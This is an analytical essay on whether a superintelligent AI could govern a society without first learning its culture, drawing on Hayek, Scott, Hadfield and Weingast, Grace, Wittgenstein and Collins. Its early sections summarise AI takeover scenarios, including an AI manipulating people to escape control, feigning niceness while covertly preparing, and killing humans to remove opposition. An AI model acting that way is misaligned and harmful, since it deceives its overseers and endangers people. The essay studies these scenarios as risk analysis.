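# Whether a superintelligent AI could govern people without first learning their culture

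## What the claim says and what it means to govern

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build one. Much of the writing on its risks asks whether it could take control of human societies. A narrower question is whether it could govern a society without first learning that society's culture (its norms, customs and shared meanings). Some writers think it could not, while others think it would learn the culture easily, or that a powerful enough ruler would not need to.

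In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. In the takeover that the chapter sketches, the AI also pretends to be nice while it prepares covertly, which requires it to know what people consider nice.

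In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) wrote that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral, and that an AI which seems completely amoral will be "at a very great disadvantage in manipulating people". He saw some truth in the idea, found in *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. But he considered understanding ethics as contemporary humans do "one of the easier problems facing AI", and said a system would need that understanding anyway to follow a story.

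Davis was mainly concerned with safety. He saw no great technical difficulty in getting an AI that can understand human morality to follow it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. The two disagree less about what an AI would know than about what it would want, though they differ over whether every powerful AI would have social understanding from the start. Davis told an interviewer, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), that any intelligence comparable to a human one would need a large degree of common sense. Bensinger thought engineers could probably build a general AI without solving every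 problem in AI, and he expected such a system to specialise in some domains and neglect others. On his view, an AI could for a time be formidable at engineering and poor at dealing with people.

Each man also had a thought experiment about a time traveller. Davis imagined a genius from 2019 in a Neolithic village and observed that the villagers could kill him, however much he knew. Bensinger imagined someone going back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and thought this person could conceivably gain dominant wealth and power. Neither specified whether the traveller speaks the language or knows how to greet a chief, and the outcome may depend a good deal on that.

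No superintelligence exists, so much of the evidence has to come from weaker systems, especially large language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, describes these as machine-learning models that learn to predict patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words or more. Developers then usually train them further on feedback from people or automated graders. Such a model learns about a culture mainly from what its members have written, so much of the argument concerns what text leaves out. Engineers might build a superintelligence quite differently, so a weakness in present models is only indirect evidence about it.

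### The three parts of the claim

The claim is that an AI system can govern a society effectively only if it has already learned that society's culture. Someone can accept this without believing that such knowledge is enough. One clear case of a ruler who governed a society effectively without knowing its culture would count against the claim, provided that both sides agree on what "effectively" means.

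The claim bundles together three assertions:

- Effective rule needs cultural knowledge.
- The ruler must have that knowledge before it starts to rule.
- The only way to get it is to take part in the life of the group.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A ruler might need to know the culture but be able to learn it in office, relying on force or inherited officials in the meantime. It might need the knowledge beforehand but be able to find all of it in a library. Or perhaps socialisation (living in a group and being corrected by its members) is the only way to learn a culture, but a ruler can govern without learning one.

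Davis's remarks support only the claim that an AI would need knowledge to manipulate people, which is a smaller thing than ruling them. He seems to have assumed that the AI would not need to participate in their culture. His safety proposal was to choose a set of admirable dead people and instruct the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would learn what they disapproved of by reading their biographies on the web.

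Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) provide support for participation in *Reading the Room*. They argue that norms change too fast, and vary too much between communities, for the knowledge a model gains in training to keep up. They say an AI agent therefore needs normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. But they are writing about agents that join a group as newcomers, and people may hide from a ruler the disapproval they would show a newcomer.

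Learning a culture is a cognitive task, and a superintelligent AI is by definition better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks, so it would presumably learn a culture better than the best anthropologist. A defender of the claim therefore cannot argue that the AI would learn slowly. The obstacle has to be that the AI lacks access to some of the material, or that the learning takes time it cannot shorten, because people reveal what they expect of each other only as events unfold.

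In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue for the much stronger thesis that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, the question about culture never arises. The claim discussed here grants that a superintelligence could exist and denies only that it could govern people without first learning their culture.

### Four tasks of rule

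"Govern" covers at least four tasks: taking power, keeping it, administering a society, and governing it with the consent of its members. A ruler can succeed at one and fail at the others. Suppose an AI announces a new tax, a flat yearly sum from every household in a country. Each row of the table describes a different possible outcome.

| Task | What success means for the tax | How it could succeed while the others fail |
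|---|---|---|
| Taking power | No rival body can issue or cancel the tax order | The AI seizes the treasury's computers and its decree stands unopposed. Households ignore it, and within a month the army brings the old government back. |
| Keeping power | The ruler survives whatever opposition the tax provokes | A government hands its office to the AI, which exempts soldiers and police from the tax. It stays for decades, collects little and has few friends outside the barracks. |
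| Administering | Money arrives at a bearable cost and pays for order and services | A human government has the AI run its tax office. The rolls are accurate and the roads get mended, but people pay only from fear of being caught, and a revolt over the tax brings the government down. |
| Governing with consent | Households pay without anyone watching, because they accept the ruler's right to tax them | People accept the AI as their ruler and pay up willingly. Its rolls list the wrong houses, its clerks lose the money, and a rival marches into the capital. |

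Political scientists have names for what distinguishes the last row. Voluntary compliance is obeying a rule without individual watching or punishment. Legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a ruler has the right to command. (Philosophers often use "legitimacy" for the right itself, which a ruler might lack even if everyone believed in it.)

The distinction matters because cultural knowledge may be indispensable for one task and nearly useless for another. People who say that no outsider can govern a people it does not understand can be right, and so can those who reply that conquerors have done so, because the first group is usually thinking of administration or consent and the second of taking power.

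### Five kinds of cultural knowledge

"Culture", like "govern", can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025), a survey of work linking AI and cognitive science, defines it to include learned behaviours, beliefs, values, rituals and institutions, all passed down through generations. A ruler could know many of these things and be ignorant of the rest. The household tax example can again help sort them.

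Some of the knowledge the ruler needs is of facts and laws, such as what the existing tax code exempts, how the census defines a household, and in which month farmers have cash. Most of this is written down, and hardly anyone doubts that an AI could learn it by reading.

Unwritten norms are harder. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group share and enforce on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes it as a rule that marks out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, backed by social sanctions. Wynn and colleagues stress that groups class almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, and that they enforce arbitrary "silly rules" about dress or greetings as vigorously as useful ones. Often the punishment is silence or exclusion, which does not tell the offender which rule he broke. For example, people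 in a district may hold that nobody should ask a household in mourning for money. A collector who knocks there finds every other door in the street shut the next day, and no one explains why.

Norms also depend on what people expect of each other. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* outlines the account of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow them and to think they ought to be followed. A household may pay its share readily while it believes that the neighbours are paying, and stop when it begins to doubt this.

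Shared meanings and symbols also affect how people receive a policy. An economist might consider a flat levy per household crude but harmless. People whose grandparents paid a head tax to a conqueror may see it as tribute and feel humiliated by paying it. The same amount may cause no trouble if the ruler calls it a share in the upkeep of the dykes and collects it on the day when villages have always mended them.

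Much of the skill of applying and bending rules is tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to describe how they do it. An experienced collector knows in a similar way which late payers to leave alone after a bad harvest, and whether an offer of tea is hospitality or the start of a bribe. The political scientist James C. Scott called this sort of practical local knowledge *metis*. A machine might still learn a rule that the collector cannot state, since machine-learning systems pick up many unstated rules from examples, but it would need examples, and nobody may have recorded any.

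The last kind concerns who will obey whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* calls something mutual knowledge when each member of a group knows it. Its example is a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. This doesn't imply anything about what any student thinks the others know. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows the thing, and so on without end.

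People need common knowledge, or something near it, to act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume argued in 1740 that coordinated activity requires all the parties to know what behaviour to expect from one another. The Melting Asphalt blog post *Common Knowledge*, which draws on Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*, applies the idea to an oppressive regime. Every citizen may know from experience that the regime is terrible without this being common knowledge. The same could be true of the tax. Suppose every household thinks it unjust but pays because it expects the others to pay. Then one man refuses loudly in the market square, and collection in the district stops, although nobody there has learned anything new about the tax. A ruler that knew only each household's private opinion would not have predicted this. It would also have needed to know what the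 households expected of one another, and to change those expectations it would have had to act in public.

Knowledge of this last kind may matter even to a ruler that doesn't care about consent. A coup's success can depend on whether each officer expects the others to obey the new orders, and a usurper who misjudges those expectations may fail at the first of the four tasks, however well armed he is.

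### Why the answer matters

The claim matters in practice because it bears on catastrophic risk. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk that sufficiently advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity (roughly, have goals that conflict with ours) and able to overpower us. If all three parts of the claim are true, an AI that wanted to rule would first have to spend time, perhaps a long time, taking part in human life, which would give people time to notice what it was doing. The claim might then be a reason to expect takeover later, or not at all. If cultural knowledge is necessary only for administration and consent, the outlook is worse, because an AI could seize power without that knowledge and then govern badly, causing famines or revolts that it neither intended nor understood.

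Even if the claim is true, it would not protect people in some cases. *Superintelligence 8* summarises a takeover in which the AI perhaps kills the humans at the start of the last stage to remove opposition, and it would then have no need to know their culture. Forethought also lists the danger of human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. That person could supply the cultural knowledge or hire people who have it. If the claim is false, believing it could do harm by leading governments to rely on an AI's clumsiness with people as a safeguard.

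Writers disagree about different parts of the claim. Some hold that governing requires cultural knowledge, because plans made without it fail when put into practice locally. Others agree but expect an AI to get that knowledge from text, since people have written so much about how they live. A third group thinks a culture can be learned only by living in it and being corrected. A fourth doubts that a ruler needs to know the culture at all, because one with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, could compel people or rearrange their society to suit itself. A fifth group sees acceptance as the obstacle. Rost (2026), for example, takes up the philosopher David Estlund's point in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to govern.

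## The view that rule depends on cultural knowledge

Writers who think a ruler must know a culture to govern it well give different reasons. Some hold that the knowledge needed to run a society is scattered among its members and that most of it never reaches the government. Others observe that ordinary people do much of the enforcing of rules, and that they can do so only if they agree on what counts as breaking them. Still others argue that people owe their power mainly to what their societies have accumulated, so even a brilliant newcomer would have little power without it. Most of this writing is about human governments and markets, and some of it applies to an AI ruler better than the rest.

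### Knowledge that stays with the person on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central authority could plan an economy. He wrote that no single mind ever has all the relevant facts, because people hold them in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If one mind did have them, only a problem of logic would remain. Hayek allowed that a panel of experts might be the best keeper of scientific knowledge, but he was interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may earn his living by knowing which tramp steamers will sail half empty, and a factory hand may know of an unused machine.

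Hayek argued that reports sent to the capital can't give a central authority all the knowledge it needs. The authority gets its information as statistics, and whoever compiles statistics has to count as alike things that differ in location or quality. Sometimes the right decision depends on those differences. Conditions also change daily, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in. He concluded that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who then needs only a little news from elsewhere, which prices can supply. If a source of tin fails, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

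Hayek's examples are commercial, but he thought the same problem arose with language and most of our cultural inheritance. He wrote that people constantly follow rules whose meaning they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not have individually. A ruler who tried to learn a culture by asking about it would therefore have trouble. Villagers who never ask a household in mourning for money might be unable to say what the custom is for, and the ruler might learn its purpose only after abolishing it.

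Greater intelligence does not by itself solve Hayek's problem, because the difficulty is getting the facts. But statistics lost detail partly because human readers could not take in more. A planning board in 1945 could read only summaries, whereas an AI might read every household's records separately and as often as they changed. It would still miss whatever people chose not to record or report, and a farmer who expects the government to take his surplus has good reason not to report it. Hayek noted that others can use a person's special knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or have his active cooperation.

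Under Hayek's remedy, moreover, the government does not need to know very much. If it lets people trade and run their own affairs, it benefits from their local knowledge without having to learn it. So his argument is strong against a ruler who wants to direct people's work in detail, but considerably weaker against one who taxes them and otherwise leaves them alone.

### Villagisation in Tanzania

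James C. Scott made a similar argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). One of his examples of *metis*, or practical knowledge gained from experience, is that of local pilots, who take over from ships' captains in harbours because they know the currents and sandbars. He also repeats the story that Native Americans told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed date in an almanac, this rule accounts for a late spring.

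In Scott's view, official rules work only because people supplement them with such knowledge and bend them where necessary. He writes that Parisian taxi drivers sometimes protested by obeying every traffic regulation to the letter, which brought the centre of the city to a halt. An AI government that issued complete and consistent regulations, and got everyone to obey them, might cause similar paralysis. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the related worry that AI agents that take over people's jobs may weaken the informal understandings on which social order depends, if those agents don't recognise norms.

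Tanzania is one of Scott's main cases. Its first president, Julius Nyerere, wanted rural families, many of whom lived in scattered homes, to move into villages. There the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and people could farm together by modern methods. At first he relied on persuasion, and relatively few families moved. In 1973 he made the move compulsory. By Scott's count, officials relocated at least five million people over the next three years.

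The planners knew roughly how many people there were, where the roads ran, and what services a village should have. They put many of the new villages along main roads and set the houses in rows. This made the population easier to serve and supervise, or in Scott's term, more legible.

They paid much less attention to why people had lived so far apart. Families had built near their fields so they could keep animals off the crops. They moved their plots as the soil wore out, and they grew several crops on different kinds of ground so that one failure would not ruin them. Herders moved to find grazing and water. Hardly anyone had written this down, and officials tended to see it as backward.

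After the move, many farmers faced a long walk to their fields. According to Scott, about 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Farmers' knowledge of their old plots was of limited use on the new ones. Food production fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said that the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

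Nyerere was the son of a chief from northern Tanzania, so he almost certainly understood the country's culture in general. But his government lacked knowledge of particular farm fields and habits, which no general account of the culture would have contained. Some of what it missed concerned soil and rainfall, which an AI with good satellite data might have understood better than Nyerere's officials did.

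One objection to Scott is that he chose his cases because they failed. The same confidence in general, scientific methods was also behind the high-yield crops and synthetic fertilisers of the Green Revolution, which spread standard techniques across continents and saved millions of people from starvation. Scott thinks the worst disasters happen when a government with great ambitions for remaking society can impose them on a population too weak to resist. He does not claim that every large plan fails. But his book leaves out most of the planners who succeeded without local knowledge, so it cannot show how often such planners fail.

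Ignorance may not be the main cause of the failures. Drought hit Tanzania in the same years, the state paid farmers low prices for their crops, and in some places officials burned houses to stop people from going back to them. Soviet collectivisation, which Scott also discusses, is even harder to blame on ignorance. The government merged peasant farms into large collectives and took grain from them by quota, and the famine of 1932–33 killed between five and nine million people. Collectivisation destroyed much local farming knowledge, but a government that understood farming perfectly could still have starved the villages by taking that much grain.

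However, force can allow a ruler to remain ignorant. Few Tanzanians moved voluntarily, which was evidence that the plan did not suit them, but compulsion let the government carry on without finding out why. A ruler with overwhelming force would be at greater risk of this than Nyerere was, because fewer people would dare to refuse.

### Ordinary people as enforcers

A ruler could know all the local facts and still need people to uphold its rules. In *What is Law?* (2012), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast model a legal order in which ordinary people do all the punishing. Their historical examples of law without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland and gold rush California.

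The model has one seller and two buyers, who trade repeatedly. Now and then the seller gets a chance to cut costs at one buyer's expense. A buyer can respond only by refusing to trade in the next period, and only a boycott by both buyers costs the seller enough to deter him. But each buyer has their own view of what counts as cheating, which neither the other buyer nor the seller can discover. The buyers therefore need a public authority, such as a court, a guild or the elders of a village, to declare which acts are breaches, though it needs no power to punish.

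In the model, a buyer gives up a good bargain when the seller has cheated someone else, because she wants to preserve the arrangement. If she went on trading, the seller and the other buyer would conclude that she no longer supported the rules, and nothing would then deter the seller from cheating her. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the public rules match her own idea of cheating often enough and she expects the other buyer to join in. For that, the rules and the way people interpret them have to be common knowledge, not just known to her.

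Suppose a seller with two buyers gains 3 by cheating one of them and loses 2 for each buyer who boycotts him. The cheated buyer always boycotts, and the other boycotts with probability *p*. The seller's expected loss is then 2 + 2*p*, which exceeds his gain of 3 if *p* is greater than 0.5.

Let *p* be the chance that the second buyer sees a breach and then boycotts the seller. By local custom, goods are due by the second market day after a sale, and everyone understands this. A new ruler, wanting more precision, decrees that sellers must deliver within seven days. It does not know that the town stops work for a two-day festival, or that people disagree about whether festival days count. A seller delivers on the ninth day. The buyer who was waiting is furious, but the second buyer may think he was on time.

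| Situation | Chance she sees a breach | Chance she then boycotts | *p* | Seller's expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old custom | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.62 | No |
| The decree, which people read differently | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 3.08 | No, but only just |
| The decree, once she doubts that others read it as she does | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 2.84 | Yes |

The decree fails because the second buyer has grown unsure of her neighbours, even though the townspeople are no more tolerant of cheating and a boycott would hurt the seller as much as before. The ruler could make up the difference by force. A fine of 4, imposed on one cheat in twenty, would add 0.2 to the expected loss and bring it to 3.04. But the ruler would then need inspectors in every trade that the decree's wording had confused. If people stopped boycotting on each other's behalf altogether, the ruler would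 have to impose an expected penalty of more than 1 for every temptation to cheat.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) apply the model to projects that try to bring the rule of law to a country by writing a legal code and building up its courts and police. They suspect, but do not test, that a major reason such projects have failed is that reformers overlooked the systems of norms, and often of law, that people already had.

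Hadfield and Weingast do not quite claim that a ruler must know a culture, and they avoid using "culture" as an explanation because they find such explanations vague. In their model, each buyer's standards are private, so even a native ruler could not know them all. The solution is an open procedure in which people can present their own evidence and argue about how the rules apply to them. A ruler might begin in ignorance and learn from those arguments, or it might keep the existing courts. The rules also have to satisfy only the people whose help with enforcement is essential. If an elite can keep order by itself, the rules need not satisfy the peasants, and the ruler need not know what they think.

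### Rules with no obvious purpose

Many norms do not seem to do anybody much good. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use the deliberately provocative word "silly" for a rule if one person's obedience to it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else.

The main example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An efficient administrator would want to stop this, but the way to make an arrow is evidently a norm for the Awá. The one man who makes his arrows differently, much longer and with bright feathers, is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

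Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that such rules help people find out whether their neighbours will still punish serious offences. The probability that they will is *p* in the example of the seller. It is hard to observe directly, because serious offences are rare where people expect punishment. Matters of dress and manners come up all the time, so everyone can easily see who is prepared to object.

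They tested the idea by simulating groups of 100 agents. In an important matter, an agent gains 1 if a bystander is willing to punish an offence against it and loses 1 if not, so members benefit on average only when more than half the group are punishers. Agents that lose confidence in the group leave for good. In one simulation 60 per cent of members were punishers, but a shock had left the agents unsure of this, so they relied heavily on what they saw next. Such an agent would lower its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent after meeting a single non-punisher, whereas one with long experience of the group would lower it only to about 59.

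Silly rules helped the shaken groups recover, provided that agents lost very little by taking a stand. When nine out of ten encounters concerned silly rules, an agent had ten encounters to learn from for every important one. About three-quarters of these groups lasted 250 time steps, with half their members left on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members before they settled down. In another simulation, only 40 per cent of the agents were punishers, so agents would have done better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In a settled group, however, members already knew how far they could rely on one another, so silly rules were only a burden and made collapse more likely.

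These results come from simple simulated agents. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and Wynn and colleagues build their tests of language models around silly rules. Whether real societies work this way is less certain. If they do, a new ruler who abolished pointless customs after a conquest, when people would be unsure of one another, would remove one way for them to regain trust in each other.

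The ruler could avoid this mistake by leaving the customs alone, even without understanding them. That would be harder for an AI that governed through many AI officials. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the question of what happens when many artificial agents enter a human group and ignore its silly rules, since people would then have fewer chances to see who is willing to punish. Teaching the officials the rules would also take local knowledge, because silly rules can vary between places for no reason, unlike important rules, which tend to vary only when something causes them to. The silly rules of one district are therefore a poor guide to those of the next.

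### What a society has accumulated

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions the argument that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. She thinks people are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob also has banks, instant messaging and other ways to cooperate with very large numbers of people, and his own intelligence explains hardly any of these advantages.

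She concludes that a machine only as intelligent as a person would achieve almost nothing by itself. A somewhat cleverer one probably wouldn't have much better technology than everyone else, because a single mind adds so little to shared knowledge. The Manhattan Project, she points out, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Davis's genius in the Neolithic village is in a similar position to Alice, because he has left behind the society that made his knowledge useful.

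Grace herself gives the main reply to this view, which is that an AI might inherit the stock of cultural knowledge, perhaps by reading most of what matters on the internet. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at extracting information from it and at coordinating with each other. She is less sure that all of it is available to read. People also learn by copying habits and customs, directly from one another, and by using things such as factories, which contain the results of work that may never have been described. But she expects that AI systems could use these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

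Grace says that a person's power varies enormously with whether he has a job, a vote, money or the presidency. People may refuse to grant such things to an AI, which would be a serious obstacle if it were trying to rise through society. But it would then lack their permission, and reading more about their culture would not supply that.

Grace's argument mainly concerns systems somewhat more capable than the best humans. It is weaker when applied to a superintelligence, and perhaps very weak for one that runs as a great many cooperating copies, since she makes an exception for anything on the scale of a society. Her argument also does not by itself show that an AI would need to know the culture of the people it governs. Bob's power comes largely from science, technology and institutions, and for most purposes it does not matter which culture they came from. An AI could learn metallurgy and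 banking from the whole world's books and still not know how people in a particular district treat a household in mourning.

### How far these arguments reach

The argument from scattered knowledge bears mainly on administration. Villagisation failed as a farming policy, but Nyerere remained president until 1985 and then stepped down by choice, so a ruler can evidently make very large mistakes of this kind and keep power. Hadfield and Weingast's model concerns both administration, which includes keeping order, and consent, because people who boycott a cheat without being ordered to are upholding the law voluntarily. It may also bear on keeping power. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* notes that the seller could stand for a sovereign whom the citizens want to restrain, and a ruler that does not know what its subjects would all recognise as an outrage may commit one and unite them against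 it. Grace's argument applies to all four tasks, but it is mostly about the need for technology and a place in society, and only in small part about knowledge of the people to be ruled. None of the three arguments yet shows that an AI would have to understand a people's norms to seize power over them.

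## Two views of how cultural knowledge is learned

Suppose that a ruler needs cultural knowledge for at least some of its tasks. On the participation view, an AI could get that knowledge only by living among the people and being corrected by them, while on the text view it could learn what it needs by reading. Most of the writers on either side were thinking about intelligence or language rather than government, and one of them has made arguments for both views.

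### Why rules run out

The participation view owes much to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who is taught to write a series of numbers by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he took the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000", which fitted every example he had seen. The teacher could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he might misread that one too.

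No rule specifies how to apply it in every case. Wittgenstein thought that a shared practice settles this. People train newcomers to apply the rule as everyone else does and correct those who don't. Without such a custom, there would be no difference between following a rule and merely thinking one was following it.

The custom of not asking a household in mourning for money has the same gap. Anyone could write it in one sentence, but that sentence would not cover how long mourning lasts, whether a printed notice counts as asking, or what the collector should do if the widow brings out the money herself. Local people would probably agree on most of these cases without much thought, even if none had ever come up.

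This is a strong argument against governing from a rulebook, but a weaker one for having to learn a culture by taking part in it, because every learner faces the same difficulty. A child also meets only a limited number of examples, which fit any number of rules, and usually handles new cases correctly because children generalise much as other people do. Wittgenstein's example doesn't show whether a machine trained on text would do the same, since that depends on the machine.

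The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied similar ideas to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He distinguished knowing that something is so, which people can state and reason about step by step, from knowing how to act, which lets them assess a situation and respond. He thought that know-how depends on a background of goals, bodily habits and culture, which directs people's attention to what matters. An experienced tax collector who enters a house notices the covered mirrors and ignores the curtains, though nobody ever gave him a rule about either. The programs of Dreyfus's day contained facts and rules that programmers had typed in. Such a program would have needed more rules to determine which facts were relevant, and then further rules for applying those. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could capture the background in symbols.

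Language models learn patterns from examples, so an argument against typed-in rules doesn't apply to them directly. The history of chess is another reason for caution. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) recalls that Dreyfus expected grandmasters to keep beating computers, because grandmasters took in the whole board in a way that no calculating program could. The programs won anyway, by calculating a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the positions they reached. Later programs learned on their own by playing millions of games.

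Machines can evidently use different methods from people to do the same things. A chess program, for example, can learn by playing against itself, because the fixed rules always let it find out whether it has won. A program can't practise tax collection this way, because only the neighbours can say whether the collector has insulted the household.

### Growing up in a society

Collins has developed the participation view for AI in more detail than most. He holds that knowledge belongs to groups and that individual brains mostly extract it from the groups around them. He calls this ability socialness, which he defined in 1998 as "the capacity to attain social fluency in one or more cultures". He thinks earlier AI programs lacked it because programmers had described social life from outside and turned their descriptions into rules.

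He compares a society to a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets. At the top is the whole society, where nearly everyone shares knowledge such as the native language, the moral code, and the difference between clean and dirty. Below that are groups such as farmers, Christians and scientists. The scientists include physicists, and the physicists include those who look for gravitational waves. The small groups sit inside the large ones and also make them up, and each person belongs to several. People enter groups of every size in the same way, by immersion. The members of a group in this sense share tacit knowledge, which brown-haired people as such do not. A stranger nobody could see could therefore pass for brown-haired by lying, but if he claimed to be a chemist, a real chemist could soon tell that he wasn't.

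On this view, a country has some culture that everyone shares and many groups with cultures of their own, so there is no single culture for a ruler to learn. No human ruler has ever belonged to more than a few of these groups. An AI would therefore not need an ideal insider's knowledge of the country to govern as well as existing governments do.

Collins divides socialisation into three stages, though he admits the division is somewhat arbitrary. The last column of the table gives his view of what a language model has instead.

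| Stage | Where it happens | What people learn | What a language model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The family or a small tribe | Native spoken language and moral concepts | Nothing at first; later, corrections that its developers arrange |
| Secondary | School | Written language and early technical concepts | A start partway through this stage, from text alone |
| Tertiary | University or apprenticeship | Specialist language and skills | What specialists have put online |

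The first stage matters most to Collins's argument. He speculates that babies get their idea of truth from adults who call an object by the same name every time. If adults called a rattle a "rattle" one day and a "dog" the next, the child might never learn to name things, or that there is a stable world to name. A family can provide this stability because it is small and keeps out most of the world's opinions. The internet lets in all of those opinions, and cranks can win followers and money there, so how often an opinion appears is a poor guide to whether the society holds it. Collins therefore denies that learning from the internet is socialisation.

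Collins thinks that a conscious newborn who could somehow read, but who knew the world only through the internet, would fail to form a stable picture of it, just as language models do. He offers this example in reply to anyone who would say that language models go wrong because they are not conscious.

Developers correct their models by paying people to rate or label examples and then training on the results. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, in which programmers act as surrogate parents. A child learns the basics before meeting the world's disagreements, whereas a model has already been trained on those disagreements when the correction begins. Someone at the company also has to decide what to teach the model.

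Much of this concerns whether a model has a moral compass of its own. A ruler might lack one and still know very well what its subjects consider right, as Davis and Bensinger both assumed. Collins's evidence is also mainly about truth. He asked ChatGPT about himself, and it credited him with six books, of which one did not exist and two were other people's works with altered titles. (A referee told him that a newer version no longer made the mistake. He replied that a fix for book titles might leave the general tendency in place.)

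His point about opinions is more directly relevant to governing. Suppose a few furious men with large followings write most of the posts about the household tax. A ruler that judged the country's mood by counting posts would expect a revolt, and might provoke one by preparing for it. But people also write about who is a crank and who is worth listening to, so a careful reader might be able to correct for this.

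### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a case that bears on whether reading is enough to identify a crank. Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for about 45 years, sent some of them a paper and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper, by a university physics professor, argued that the standard kind of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum, was badly flawed. One of the physicists remarked that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they still ignored the paper.

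The physicists gave several reasons for dismissing the paper. They had never heard of the author, who had accomplished little, or of the journal, whose contributors seemed mostly to cite one another. Something about the style was wrong, and the time for attacks on the theory of relativity, such as this one, had passed. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them where to look and what not to read. He and Thorne, a computer scientist, argue that people learn this kind of judgement mainly by talking in small, closed groups of experts, and language models take no part in those conversations.

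Some of these reasons may be easier to find in writing than Collins and Thorne suggest. Databases record who cites whom, and a model that had read most of physics could notice that hardly anybody mentions the fringe paper's author. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria, but they object that ignoring whatever few people mention would also exclude every new idea. When the physicist Joe Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, his colleagues considered the claim because he had earned their respect. This is a reasonable objection to crude counting, but Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to a language model. The case therefore shows only how physicists decide, and a model might have reached the same verdict in another way.

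Their example of a laser is better evidence that the written record can leave out something essential. Scientists who built a certain high-voltage gas laser from circuit diagrams would naturally put the capacitor, which was about as big as a car battery, on the bench, and the laser would fail. Scientists who had spent time with a group whose laser worked copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which the laser needed in order to work. The reason entered the written record only later, once it was widely understood.

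A superintelligence might have worked out the trick from the physics, but it could not work out a mourning custom that way, because no theory implies that people must wait forty days rather than thirty. Collins and Thorne think that knowledge of every kind tends to pass from talk into writing while new, unwritten knowledge keeps appearing. If so, an AI ruler that relied on text would always be somewhat behind, and furthest behind when customs were changing fastest, perhaps because it had come to power.

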